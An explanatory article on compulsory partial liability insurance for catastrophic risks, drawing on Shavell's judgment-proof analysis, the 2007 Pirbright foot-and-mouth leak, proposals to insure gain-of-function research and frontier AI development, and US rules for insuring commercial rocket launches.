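# Partial liability insurance as a way to regulate catastrophic risk

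## Why liability alone fails when the harm exceeds the firm

Partial liability insurance is a proposed way of regulating activities that could do more damage than the people running them could ever pay for. Research on dangerous viruses is one such activity and nuclear power is another. Under the proposal, the law would oblige the operator to insure some of the harm it might do to outsiders, up to a large fixed sum. The insurer would charge for carrying that risk, and the charge would give the operator a reason to work more safely or to do something else. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, worked the idea out for experiments on viruses that might start a pandemic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a version aimed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train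 the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business.)

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. A laboratory planning an experiment pays for salaries and equipment, but not for the risk that a virus escapes, because strangers would bear that harm. Economic theory predicts that people who can take risks at others' expense will take too many.

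### How liability puts the cost back

Liability law, the oldest remedy, makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. The prospect of paying encourages firms to prevent accidents. For example, a chemical plant might have a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours 500 million dollars. Its expected damages (each possible accident's probability times its harm, added up) are 5 million dollars a year. A safety system that halves the chance of an accident reduces expected harm by 2.5 million a year. An owner who would have to pay for the accident will install the system if it costs 1 million a year but not if it costs 4 million, which is reasonable for society too because the system would then cost more than the harm it prevents. Cost internalisation is the term for how much of this expected harm a firm bears.

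Courts apply liability in two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the legal standard, known as due care. Either rule can lead a firm with enough money to take the right precautions, but they have different effects on whether it enters a business and at what scale. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that happen despite its care, so it can ignore them when it decides whether to build a second plant. Under strict liability, it has to pay for those accidents too. The difference matters a good deal when even excellent care leaves a small chance of disaster.

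### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis of what happens when it can't. A defendant is judgment-proof, in Shavell's sense, if it cannot pay the full amount a court awards. In his example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident exactly like one that costs $30,000, because that is all the person can lose.

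The same holds for companies. Suppose a firm worth 2 billion dollars could cause two accidents, one doing 5 billion dollars of harm and the other 1 trillion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Expected damages are 5 million dollars a year for the smaller accident and 1 billion for the larger. But either one would wipe out the firm and cost its owners at most 2 billion, so the firm's own expected loss is 2 million a year in both cases. It would therefore decline to spend 3 million a year to eliminate either risk, even though eliminating the larger one would prevent expected damages more than three hundred times that cost.

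Shavell identifies two problems that arise when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. First, the firm may enter a business it should stay out of. An electric utility with 100 million dollars might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose no more than that 100 million. Second, once it has built the plant, it may spend too little on running it safely. Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability against this second problem. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care isn't liable, while under strict liability due care only makes it less likely to have to pay. A firm with assets moderately below the harm may therefore still find due care worth its cost under negligence. A firm that is poor enough will take too little care under both rules.

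Trout points out that for large companies, the problem arises only with catastrophes. A firm worth 2 billion dollars has a strong incentive to avoid a 50 million dollar accident, and Shavell's argument does not justify compulsory insurance against it. Trout also cites studies of environmental harm that find strong evidence of the problem.

### Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, appeared on a farm in Surrey, England. Experts did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, but two organisations were working with it at a shared site in Pirbright, a few kilometres away. The Institute for Animal Health was a research body that depended largely on public money. Merial was a private company that made vaccines and grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres.

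Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, concluded that the virus most likely escaped from old, leaking drains shared by the Institute and Merial at Pirbright, and that vehicles then carried it off the site. His group could not say with confidence whose virus it was. People at Pirbright had known for years that the pipes needed replacing. According to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*, concerns about the drains dated from 2003, and the work stalled because the Institute and Merial could not agree who should pay. This is roughly what one would expect when most of the loss from a leak would fall on somebody else.

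Others bore much of the cost of the 2007 foot and mouth outbreak linked to Pirbright. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson 2008), the official review, counted eight infected premises and 2,160 slaughtered animals. It put the cost at £47 million for Defra, the government department in charge, and £100 million for the livestock industry, which faced a national ban on moving animals and a European ban on exports. The outbreak was small compared with the one in 2001, which was unrelated to Pirbright and cost the country about £8 billion.

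Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the two organisations for breaching their licences but decided against it. Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reported that the shared drains made it impossible to prove which of them was responsible. A conviction would have changed little anyway, since the maximum fine was 5,000 pounds.

Farquhar and colleagues use the case to argue that nobody paid because nobody could prove which party was negligent. This is roughly true of the prosecution, but two defendants in a civil suit did pay. Fourteen farmers sued the Institute, Merial and Defra. Seven of them had lost animals to the cull, and the Institute and Merial paid those seven everything they claimed, according to Tugendhat (2009), *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, a High Court ruling on legal costs. Neither admitted liability, and each defendant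 believed that any liability lay with one of the others.

The other seven farmers got nothing, because the court dismissed their claims without a trial. Their animals were healthy, but they had lost money because government restrictions stopped them from moving or exporting stock. *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by Old Square Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the Institute, explains that these losses were either purely financial or too indirect, and that if farmers could recover them, so could hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers all over the country. Trade restrictions caused most of the damage, so the people who suffered the losses bore most of the cost. English law gave them no claim, even assuming, as the court did for the sake of argument, that the laboratories had been negligent.

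Pirbright illustrates an externality much better than it illustrates insolvency. Merial had sales of over 2 billion dollars in 2006 and could presumably have met a bill for 100 million pounds. The Institute, whose total income was about 31 million pounds a year, could not have done so without government help. If the outbreak had grown to the size of the one in 2001, there would have been a judgment-proof problem as well as the legal one.

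A liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so compulsory insurance at Pirbright, with nothing else changed, would not have helped the seven farmers with healthy animals. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that liability law would also have to change. They suggest that governments may need to impose liability for accidents without negligence and specify which losses count.

### What a liability policy does

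Under a liability policy, an insurer agrees to pay other people's claims against the policyholder in return for a premium, usually paid every year. The policyholder pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible (in Britain, the excess), and the insurer pays the rest, up to the policy's limit.

Suppose the $2 billion firm holds a policy with a $50 million deductible and a $1 billion limit. If it causes $400 million of harm, it pays $50 million and the insurer pays $350 million. If it causes $5 billion of harm, the insurer pays $1 billion, the firm pays until its $2 billion runs out, and the victims do not receive the remaining $2 billion.

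An insurer usually passes part of a risk that large to other insurers in exchange for part of the premium. This is called reinsurance, and it lets companies around the world share a loss that might ruin any one of them. The premium has to cover the average payout, the insurer's expenses and profit, and some allowance for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the risk.

People take less care when insurance will pay for their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it with deductibles, inspections and lower prices for safer customers, all of which depend on seeing what the customer is doing. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. If the insurer can check the equipment but can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has little reason to spend money on training. Without the policy,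 it would have its own $200 million to lose, so compulsory insurance can make a plant more dangerous than no insurance would.

### Why firms do not insure against catastrophe by choice

Shavell argues that a firm facing ruin may still not want liability cover, because most of the money would protect other people. If the person with 30,000 dollars buys 100,000 dollars of cover, 70 per cent of the premium goes towards liabilities that he would never have paid. For the 2 billion dollar firm, the share is 60 per cent for a 5 billion dollar accident and 99.8 per cent for the trillion-dollar accident. If the trillion-dollar accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, full cover would cost at least 1 billion dollars a year, half the firm's assets, to spare it an expected annual loss of 2 million dollars.

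If a firm with 2 billion dollars in assets causes 5 billion in harm, a 1 billion dollar policy goes entirely to the victims and the firm still goes bankrupt. Its owners gain only if the cover is large enough to keep the firm solvent, which here means more than 3 billion dollars. In Shavell's model, someone who dislikes risk will still buy full cover if his assets are not too far short of the harm, but someone indifferent to risk, which is how Trout treats most firms, buys none. Real companies buy plenty of liability insurance, partly for the insurer's help in preventing losses and handling claims, and they have good reason to cover accidents they would otherwise survive and have to pay for. The gap is in coverage for harms large enough to bankrupt them. That gap is the argument for making insurance compulsory, which Cotton-Barratt, in a policy note on risky research, compares to the rule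 that drivers must carry insurance.

### The claims the policy depends on

To work as its supporters intend, compulsory partial insurance must, among other things, put solvent capital at risk, meaning money that will still be there after the accident even if the firm is bankrupt. Insurers and reinsurers can supply that capital for losses in the billions, but not for every catastrophe. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurer.

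The premium also has to reflect how dangerous the firm's activity is. An insurer that cannot tell a careful laboratory from a sloppy one will charge both the same, so the premium won't reward care. Shavell's model suggests that requiring insurance would still be useful in that case. If liability is strict and the cover is full, the firm pays for the average harm its activity does through its premium, which discourages activities that aren't worth their risks.

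The firm then has to respond to the premium. Cotton-Barratt expects laboratories to choose safer projects where the benefits are similar, and engineers to develop better safety methods because these would lower the premium. Both expectations are plausible if the premium is large enough to notice and a safer way of working exists.

Someone other than the insurer has to deal with harm above the policy limit. Cotton-Barratt would set the limit perhaps in the billions of dollars and accepts that the insurer would not bear the full cost of the worst cases. With a limit of 10 billion dollars, 99 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss would be uninsured. Farquhar and colleagues call regulators "essential" for the worst cases.

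## What a partial insurance requirement is and the choices in designing one

A partial insurance requirement is a legal duty to insure only part of the harm an activity could cause. Before starting work, the operator must show a policy that covers the amount and kinds of harm the law specifies. The law may require cover only up to a limit, such as the first $5 billion of harm from any accident. It may also exclude some kinds of harm, such as lost trade, or require cover for only a fixed percentage of each loss.

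Suppose a university could pay out $1 billion, and one of its laboratories works on a virus that could do $100 billion of harm at worst. A partial insurance requirement might require the university to carry $5 billion of cover. A full requirement would call for a $100 billion policy. If no insurer will sell one, the full requirement amounts to a ban, even when the work is valuable and the laboratory is good.

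A minimum-assets rule would require the university to have $5 billion of its own before it starts. That keeps out operators with little to lose. But it also shuts out a careful laboratory at a poorer university, and it gives no outsider a reason to inspect a laboratory or price its risk.

A university that self-insures buys no policy and plans to pay from its own funds. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, note that many universities already do this, which makes sense for small accidents. They add that a university that self-insures everything may never look closely at what its riskiest projects could cost. One reader of *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, the forum version of Cotton-Barratt's original note, objected that Oxford would surely insure without being required to if it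 faced a liability in the billions. The reply was that the worst outcomes might cost hundreds of billions, which could be too much even for institutions that routinely self-insure.

A tax would charge the university for the risk at a rate the government sets. Farquhar and colleagues propose a similar fee, based on a central risk assessment, as their alternative to insurance. The main difference from insurance is that an insurer loses its own money if it sets the price too low.

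A licence determines whether the laboratory may do the work and under what conditions, but it does not put a price on the risk that remains once the laboratory has met those conditions. A government can easily require both a licence and insurance, as the United States does for rocket companies.

### The proposal for dangerous research, 2014 to 2017

In a 2014 note, Cotton-Barratt proposed compulsory insurance for every laboratory doing dual-use research (research that could be used for harm as well as good) with potentially catastrophic consequences, starting with work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. He wanted to adapt existing guidelines on which research needs extra oversight, because extending the requirement to all of science would create too much bureaucracy. He argued that existing safety standards focus largely on protecting laboratory workers, not the public. An insurer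 might require the highest level of containment or genetic safeguards in the virus itself.

He also addressed the objection that it is unfair to make laboratories pay for the harm their research does to outsiders when they do not collect for the benefits. He replied that research gets public funding because it benefits outsiders, and that without liability the public subsidises unsafe research relative to safe research.

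By 2016 the proposal was aimed at "gain-of-function" research, here meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Several groups had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals, and in October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research. It also commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon estimated the risk of an accident numerically but could describe the benefits only in words.

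Cotton-Barratt and colleagues built their argument on that mismatch. Scientists who review grant applications already weigh uncertain benefits against costs in money, and they could weigh risk the same way if somebody else put a price on it. Every proposal that might lead to a catastrophic accident should therefore include an independent estimate of its expected damages in its budget. If two projects each cost $1 million to run and one also has expected damages of $2 million, reviewers would see a $1 million project and a $3 million project, and would have to judge whether the riskier one was worth the extra $2 million.

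An insurance premium was one way to get that figure. The duty to insure would at first apply only to research under the American funding pause. The paper also asked the government to raise life-science budgets in proportion, so that premiums would not reduce the money for experiments. This preserves the incentive to choose safer projects only if the extra money goes into the general research budget, because a laboratory reimbursed for its own premium would have no financial reason to choose them.

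All versions of the proposal accept a cap, but they cap different things. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt proposed limiting the amount of insurance the law could require, while the 2016 and 2017 papers suggest capping liability itself, at a specific figure for the whole industry. Suppose a university with $3 billion in assets and a $5 billion policy causes $20 billion of harm. If the law caps only the required insurance, the university still owes the other $15 billion and loses everything it has. If the law caps liability at $5 billion, the insurer pays and the university keeps its $3 billion. A liability cap therefore weakens the incentive to avoid harm much more for a rich institution than for a poor one. Farquhar and colleagues recognise a related problem in nuclear power, where protecting operators from all costs above the insurable amount can encourage excessive risk-taking.

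The two papers accept a cap mostly for practical reasons. The worst pandemics would bankrupt any insurer, so the state or the public would bear the excess losses under any law, and both papers favor making this explicit. They also predict that a large enough cap would make laboratories more cautious, but neither calculates how large it would need to be.

### What lawmakers have to choose

The United States already has a partial insurance requirement for commercial rocket launches. Congress created it in 1988, partly because international treaties make a country liable for damage done by the space objects it launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launches and sets how much insurance is required, under rules published in the government's online edition of federal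 regulations (eCFR) as *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*.

Deciding which activities need cover is easy for rockets, because the requirement comes with the licence. Pathogen research is harder to define, and a laboratory could redesign an experiment to fall just outside a list of experiments that need cover. Requiring cover for too many activities may do less damage than expected. In the forum discussion of *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, one reader worried that politicians would label unpopular research as dangerous. The reply was that if the work is really safe, somebody should be willing to insure it cheaply.

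That reply depends on insurers being able to find out cheaply what is safe. Farquhar and colleagues warn that developing a model of these risks could cost insurers more than they would expect to earn in such a small market. To save on assessments, Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting one price for each broad category of work, though a safe project would then cost as much to insure as a dangerous one in the same category.

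The list of harms determines who gets paid and which dangers the premium reflects. Cotton-Barratt originally proposed that laboratories be liable only for simple, direct consequences, such as the accidental or deliberate release of a virus made there. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the list might include damage to health but perhaps not lost tourism or terrorism. The launch rules cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property. The same wording at Pirbright would have excluded the seven farmers whose animals stayed healthy, as English law did.

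Gryphon Scientific concluded that the risks from deliberate misuse looked at least as large as those from accidents. If so, a policy that covers only accidents leaves at least half the risk unpriced. Misuse is hard to cover because a court would have to connect an attack to a particular laboratory's published paper. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention "market share" liability as a possible solution. A court would divide the damages among the producers who might have caused the harm, according to their share of the market, but it is unclear what a laboratory's share would be.

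The choice between strict liability and negligence changes which accidents the insurer has to pay for. If half of the expected harm comes from accidents where nobody could prove carelessness, switching from negligence to strict liability doubles the insurer's expected payout and raises the premium accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want legislators to classify gain-of-function research as an "inherently dangerous activity", a legal category that already carries strict liability. They think courts in many common-law countries might apply strict liability to it anyway.

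The coverage limit can be the same for everybody or set separately for each activity. A single limit is simpler, but an ordinary laboratory may find it hard to buy as much coverage as suits the most dangerous one. The FAA calculates a separate amount for each launch.

Farquhar and colleagues want the deductible to be large enough that laboratories have a direct reason to avoid accidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that scientists already have enough reason to be careful, because they would suffer in other ways if their experiment seriously harmed the public. That is probably true of scientists, but it is less certain that the university's finance office has the same incentive. A deductible also helps victims only if the operator can pay it. The launch rules require the insurer to pay from the first dollar unless the launch company has put the deductible in escrow (an account that a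 third party controls) or can show that it has the money free to pay claims.

Lawmakers also have to specify who may act as the insurer. If a firm can use a captive insurer, an insurance company it owns, the requirement may amount to self-insurance. The launch rules require an insurer "of recognized reputation and responsibility" that can be sued in American courts. The policy must stay in force even if the launch company goes bankrupt or fails to pay the premium. If the company breaks the policy's terms, it may lose its own coverage, but its customers, its contractors and the government remain covered.

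Instead of buying insurance, a launch company may prove in another way that it can pay. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee that advised the regulator asked for clearer permission to use letters of credit, parent-company guarantees and surety bonds. These might compensate victims just as well as insurance. But a bank that issues a letter of credit mainly needs to know whether the company can repay it, so it has much less reason than an insurer to examine the rocket.

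The length of the policy determines how quickly the price can change. With an annual policy, a laboratory that adopts a safer method could get a discount at the next renewal, and an insurer that learned something alarming could charge more or decline to renew. Insurance for an orbital launch continues for at least 30 days after ignition or after the rocket releases its payload, whichever is later, and nobody may cancel or reduce it early without the FAA's approval. A laboratory infection might take much longer to trace, so an annual policy would have to say whether it covers accidents that happen during the year or claims made during the year.

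### Two meanings of "risk threshold"

"Risk threshold" can mean the level of danger at which the duty to insure begins. A law might exempt any experiment with expected damages below $10,000, for example, and raising that level would exempt more activities entirely. The term can also mean the probability that a regulator uses to work out how much cover to require. Changing that probability changes how much firms must insure but not which firms must do so.

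Under the launch rules, the FAA determines the maximum probable loss for each launch, defined as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the activity. A loss to outsiders counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For losses to government property and to government personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of doing at least $20 million of harm to outsiders, a 1 in 10 million chance of doing at least $90 million, and a 1 in 1 billion chance of doing at least $2 billion. Its maximum probable loss is $90 million, so the company must carry $90 million of cover. The possible $2 billion accident doesn't affect that amount. The amount also doesn't measure expected damages, which would be a tiny fraction of $90 million.

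The FAA's method simulates tens of thousands of possible outcomes and counts each casualty at $3 million, a figure that dates from 1986. Requirements are often around $100 million, or about 33 casualties. The industry committee asked the FAA to keep the $3 million figure, partly because the figure has to cover injuries as well as deaths. But the committee also cited a federal estimate of $7.5 million for the value of a life, which would make most requirements about two and a half times as large.

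The required cover cannot exceed $500 million for harm to outsiders or $100 million for government property, whatever the calculation produces. It can be lower if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable cost. The committee thought that even $300 million to $400 million would probably be unobtainable if every launch company needed it.

The government chose the threshold of 1 in 10 million so that companies would have to buy some liability insurance, and did not derive it from insurance data. Its 1996 explanation, which the committee quotes, estimated the chance of any casualty among outsiders at no more than about 1 in 1 million for a launch from a federal site. A threshold of 1 in 1 million would therefore have produced a maximum probable loss of zero, and no company would have had to buy liability insurance. The government did not believe Congress had intended that, so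 it picked a smaller probability.

The FAA committee wants to move the threshold to 1 in 1 million, which would cut the required cover in the example above from $90 million to $20 million. Its better argument is that the FAA now expects its newer methods to produce a meaningful requirement even at 1 in 1 million, which removes the original reason for the smaller probability. It also points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no outsiders. That record is encouraging but too short to establish odds of one in millions. Even if the true injury rate were 3 in 1,000, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no injuries in 1,000 launches. In August 2026, eCFR still had the threshold at 1 in 10 million.

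The threshold also applies to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) reports that the US government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing more harm than its required insurance would cover, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. With a threshold of 1 in 1 million, it would be about 1 in 100.

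Under eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the federal government can pay for harm to outsiders above the required cover, up to $1.5 billion per launch in 1989 dollars. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, put this at about $2.7 billion in 2012 dollars. Congress must approve the payment, and a party whose wilful misconduct caused the harm gets no help. The government can also pay from the first dollar when the policy has expired, or when it excludes a risk that insurers will not cover at reasonable rates.

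This protection is temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. In December 2024, SpaceNews reported that a defence bill would extend it by three years from September 2025. The current statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, covers licences for which the government receives a complete application by September 30, 2028. The GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* warned that if the FAA miscalculates and sets the insurance requirement too low, the government's share starts sooner, which can cost taxpayers money.

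### Keeping accidents quiet

An insurer that raises its price after every accident gives its customers a reason to hide accidents. Near misses are especially easy to hide because nobody outside the laboratory has noticed them, but reporting them lets other laboratories learn from a torn glove or a failed air filter before anyone falls ill. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that penalising laboratories for prompt reports could damage safety in the long run, but they believe a good design can avoid this.

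Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums in response. This removes the penalty for reporting, but it also stops insurers from pricing on some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. An insurer that cannot charge a laboratory more after its third leak will probably charge every laboratory more from the start. A narrower rule might forbid increases for a laboratory that reports a near miss promptly but allow them for one that conceals it. Another possibility is to make reporting a condition of the licence, as the launch rules do. A company must promptly tell the FAA about changes to the information behind its maximum probable loss, and it can lose its licence for breaking the rules. A regulator could require laboratories to report near misses in the same way, though it would still have to find the ones that failed to report.

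### Moving the research abroad

If one country makes laboratories pay for risk and another does not, dangerous work may move to the second. Farquhar and colleagues reply that many researchers will want to stay at top laboratories, but they give no evidence of how strong this attraction is. Their claim is plausible for academics, though the attraction would presumably weaken if premiums took up a large part of a project's budget.

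Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that leading journals could agree to require proof of insurance for some kinds of paper. A scientist who moved abroad to avoid the premium would then struggle to publish the results. The requirement would not affect companies or governments that don't want to publish, and journals have not been strict about screening papers in the past. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals that Farquhar and colleagues cite, none reported rejecting a paper on biosecurity grounds. Still, checking for an insurance certificate is much easier than judging whether a paper is dangerous.

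Under American launch law, by contrast, US citizens need a licence even when they launch from another country, the Congressional Research Service notes. A government could likewise require insurance from its own universities, companies and grant recipients wherever they do the work. The requirement would not cover foreign laboratories that do not seek the government's funding.

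## How much of the expected harm the firm ends up paying

If a firm has a chance p of doing harm H in a given year, the expected harm is p × H. The firm can lose no more than its assets, A, so under strict liability its expected cost is p × min(A, H), where min is the smaller of the two.

Compulsory insurance raises that amount. Suppose the law requires cover up to a limit L, there is no deductible, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then p × min(L, H). When the harm exceeds the limit, the firm also stands to lose its own assets, up to the amount still owing. Together these come to p × min(L + A, H), so the firm faces the same expected cost as an uninsured firm with L more in assets. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the premium itself comes out of A.)

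Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance he expects to lose only $1,000. A $500,000 policy would cost him $5,000. He could still lose his remaining $95,000 in an accident, which adds $950 to his expected loss, so he would bear almost 60 per cent of the expected harm instead of 10 per cent.

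### An invented example

A hypothetical firm is worth $2 billion. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of harm and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. It must by law buy $10 billion of liability insurance.

| | $5 billion accident | $1 trillion accident | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Firm's expected cost, uninsured | $2 million | $0.02 million | $2.02 million (13%) |
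| Firm's expected cost with $10 billion of cover | $5 million | $0.12 million | $5.12 million (34%) |

The premium makes up $5.1 million of the last total. The other $0.02 million is the firm's expected loss of its own $2 billion in the trillion-dollar accident, because the policy is far too small to cover the damage.

Nearly all the improvement comes from the $5 billion accident. The firm used to bear 40 per cent of the expected harm from that accident and now bears all of it. For the trillion-dollar accident, its share rises from 0.2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

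If an engineer finds a way to halve the chance of the trillion-dollar accident, society gains $5 million a year. The firm's premium falls by $50,000 and its own expected loss by $10,000, so it will refuse the change if it costs more than $60,000 a year. Halving the chance of the $5 billion accident is worth $2.5 million a year to both society and the insured firm. Partial cover therefore corrects the firm's incentives for accidents that are too large for it to pay for but within the policy limit, and does little to correct them for the largest accidents.

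A higher insurance limit would raise the firm's share only slightly. Trout estimates that any one company could insure at most about $20 billion commercially. With that much cover, the firm would face $5.22 million, or 35 per cent of the expected harm. It would need $498 billion of cover to bear even half of the trillion-dollar accident, so any charge for the remaining harm would have to come from elsewhere, such as a government fee. The firm's share also falls as the worst accidents become more likely. If the trillion-dollar accident were ten times as likely, expected harm would be $105 million a year and the firm would face about 6 per cent of it.

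The same gap distorts the firm's decision about whether to do the work at all. An insured firm will go ahead with a project that earns it $8 million a year, even though the project does $15 million of expected harm. Insurance stops only the projects that earn between about $2 million and $5 million.

### Precautions that reach the tail, and precautions that don't

Some precautions make every kind of accident less likely. If better training halves the chance of both accidents, society gains $7.5 million a year. The uninsured firm would gain $1.01 million and the insured firm $2.56 million. If the training costs $2 million, only the insured firm will pay for it, and doing so also halves the chance of the trillion-dollar accident. Trout expects a similar effect with AI, where work to prevent insurable catastrophes would also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones to the extent that the two are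 correlated.

But a precaution can also make one accident less likely and the other more likely. A redesign might eliminate the $5 billion accident but triple the chance of the trillion-dollar one. Expected harm would rise by $15 million a year, yet the redesign would save an insured firm about $4.8 million and an uninsured firm about $2 million. Both would want the redesign, and insurance more than doubles the saving. An insurer might notice and object, but the redesign lowers its expected payout too.

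Measures that limit the size of an accident lower the premium even less than measures that make it rarer. If an emergency shutdown system cut the trillion-dollar accident to $500 billion, expected harm would fall by $5 million a year, but a $10 billion policy would still pay out in full, so the premium wouldn't fall.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, modelled accidents in which care affects the size of the harm but not its probability. In their model, people take the right amount of care if they have more than a threshold amount at stake, and none otherwise. For example, suppose containment costing $1 million a year would reduce the harm from an accident with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance from $5 billion to $1 billion. A firm with $1.5 billion expects to lose $1.5 million a year without containment. With it, the firm would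 spend $1 million a year and still expect to lose another $1 million, so it does nothing, even though it could have paid for the smaller accident in full. Kim and Koh find that letting people meet an asset requirement with insurance helps as long as the insurance does not make them less careful, and that the regulator should then set the requirement higher.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests worrying less about the tail, because once liability is large enough, a firm may have little more it can usefully do to prevent the accident. Raising a liability cap far beyond about $200 billion would then probably reduce activity without improving care. That may be right, but Trout offers no evidence for the figure, which is ten times what a company could insure. Society may also need less activity, as with the $8 million project.

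### When the insurer can see the precautions

The example assumed that the premium falls as soon as the firm becomes safer, which requires an insurer that can observe precautions and price them. Shavell works through a smaller case in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). A person with only $20,000 to lose has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $1,000 precaution would reduce that chance to 7 per cent. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm, but it would reduce his own expected liability by only $600, so he doesn't take it. If the law makes him buy full cover and the insurer can check whether he takes the precaution, he takes it because his premium then drops from $10,000 to $7,000.

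Shavell describes the usual law as requiring a person's assets and insurance together to reach a set total. Anyone who has to buy insurance to reach it will then take as much care as an uninsured person with assets equal to that total. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best such insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum-assets rule, because an assets rule keeps some people from taking part in the activity without making the rest more careful.

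Jost, in the 1996 article *Limited liability and the requirement to purchase insurance*, and Shavell, in earlier work, concluded that requiring full cover was best if insurers could observe how much care the insured took. Shavell qualified this in 2005 because some people would gain more from an activity than the harm they would do, yet be unable to afford the premium. For example, someone poor may value driving very highly but lack the cash to insure it. Firms can usually borrow against their expected profits, so Shavell thinks full cover remains the right target for them.

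This theory therefore gives no reason to want a low coverage limit when the insurer can monitor the firm closely. The limit exists because no insurer sells a trillion dollars of coverage.

### When the insurer cannot see them

Suppose the $2 billion firm could halve the chance of the $5 billion accident for $0.8 million a year. Uninsured, it would do so, because its expected losses would fall by $1 million a year. But suppose it must buy the $10 billion policy from an insurer that can't tell whether it has taken the precaution. The policy covers the whole $5 billion, and the premium is the same either way, so the firm saves nothing by taking the precaution and drops it. The accident is then twice as likely as it would have been without the insurance requirement.

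This is ordinary moral hazard. Shavell distinguishes it from a weaker kind, which applies when an accident would ruin the policyholder with or without insurance. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability will lose everything even if he has $500,000 of cover. But if he has paid a $30,000 premium, he has only $170,000 left to lose and will be slightly less careful. For the invented firm and the trillion-dollar accident, this effect is tiny, because a $5.1 million premium is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the firm's assets. The policy therefore does little good or harm for the largest accidents.

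A deductible restores some of the incentive to take care by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. In Shavell's case of the $1,000 precaution, someone who can pay the full $100,000 might buy only $60,000 of cover. He has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution cuts his expected loss by $1,200 and he takes it, even though nobody is checking. The insurer can predict this and charge $4,200, which is 7 per cent of the cover. A policy for the full $100,000 would cost $10,000, because the insurer would expect him to be careless.

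A deductible works best when the insured can afford to pay for the harm. The deductible would have to be $2 billion, all the firm has, to give the $2 billion firm as much reason to prevent the $5 billion accident as it had when uninsured. With a $500 million deductible, halving the risk saves the firm $0.25 million a year, compared with $1 million when it had no insurance. So a deductible can limit moral hazard, but it can't by itself make a judgment-proof firm more careful than it was without insurance. Any improvement has to come from the insurer monitoring the firm and acting on what it finds.

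The effects of a policy that covers 90 per cent of a loss also depend heavily on whether the uninsured 10 per cent is below the deductible or above the limit. The firm itself pays for harm below the deductible, which encourages it to take care. Once the firm is bankrupt, the victims bear most of the harm above the limit.

An insurer could raise the price after a claim, which gives even a fully insured driver some reason to avoid crashes but does little to prevent an accident expected once in a thousand years. It could also investigate afterwards and refuse to pay if the firm had broken the policy's safety conditions. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, explains that compulsory schemes tend to weaken this threat because lawmakers want victims to be paid. They often make the insurer pay regardless and then try to recover the money from the policyholder, who may have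 none. They often forbid deductibles as well. That leaves the insurer with monitoring, which may be expensive or impossible.

Faure cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia which found that compulsory car insurance in the United States led to more traffic deaths through moral hazard, even though drivers' own lives were at stake. This suggests that moral hazard is a real danger, but car insurance is not a close parallel to insuring a nuclear plant or a laboratory. A car insurer has thousands of small customers and cannot monitor each of them closely, while an insurer with billions at risk on one site can afford to send engineers to inspect it.

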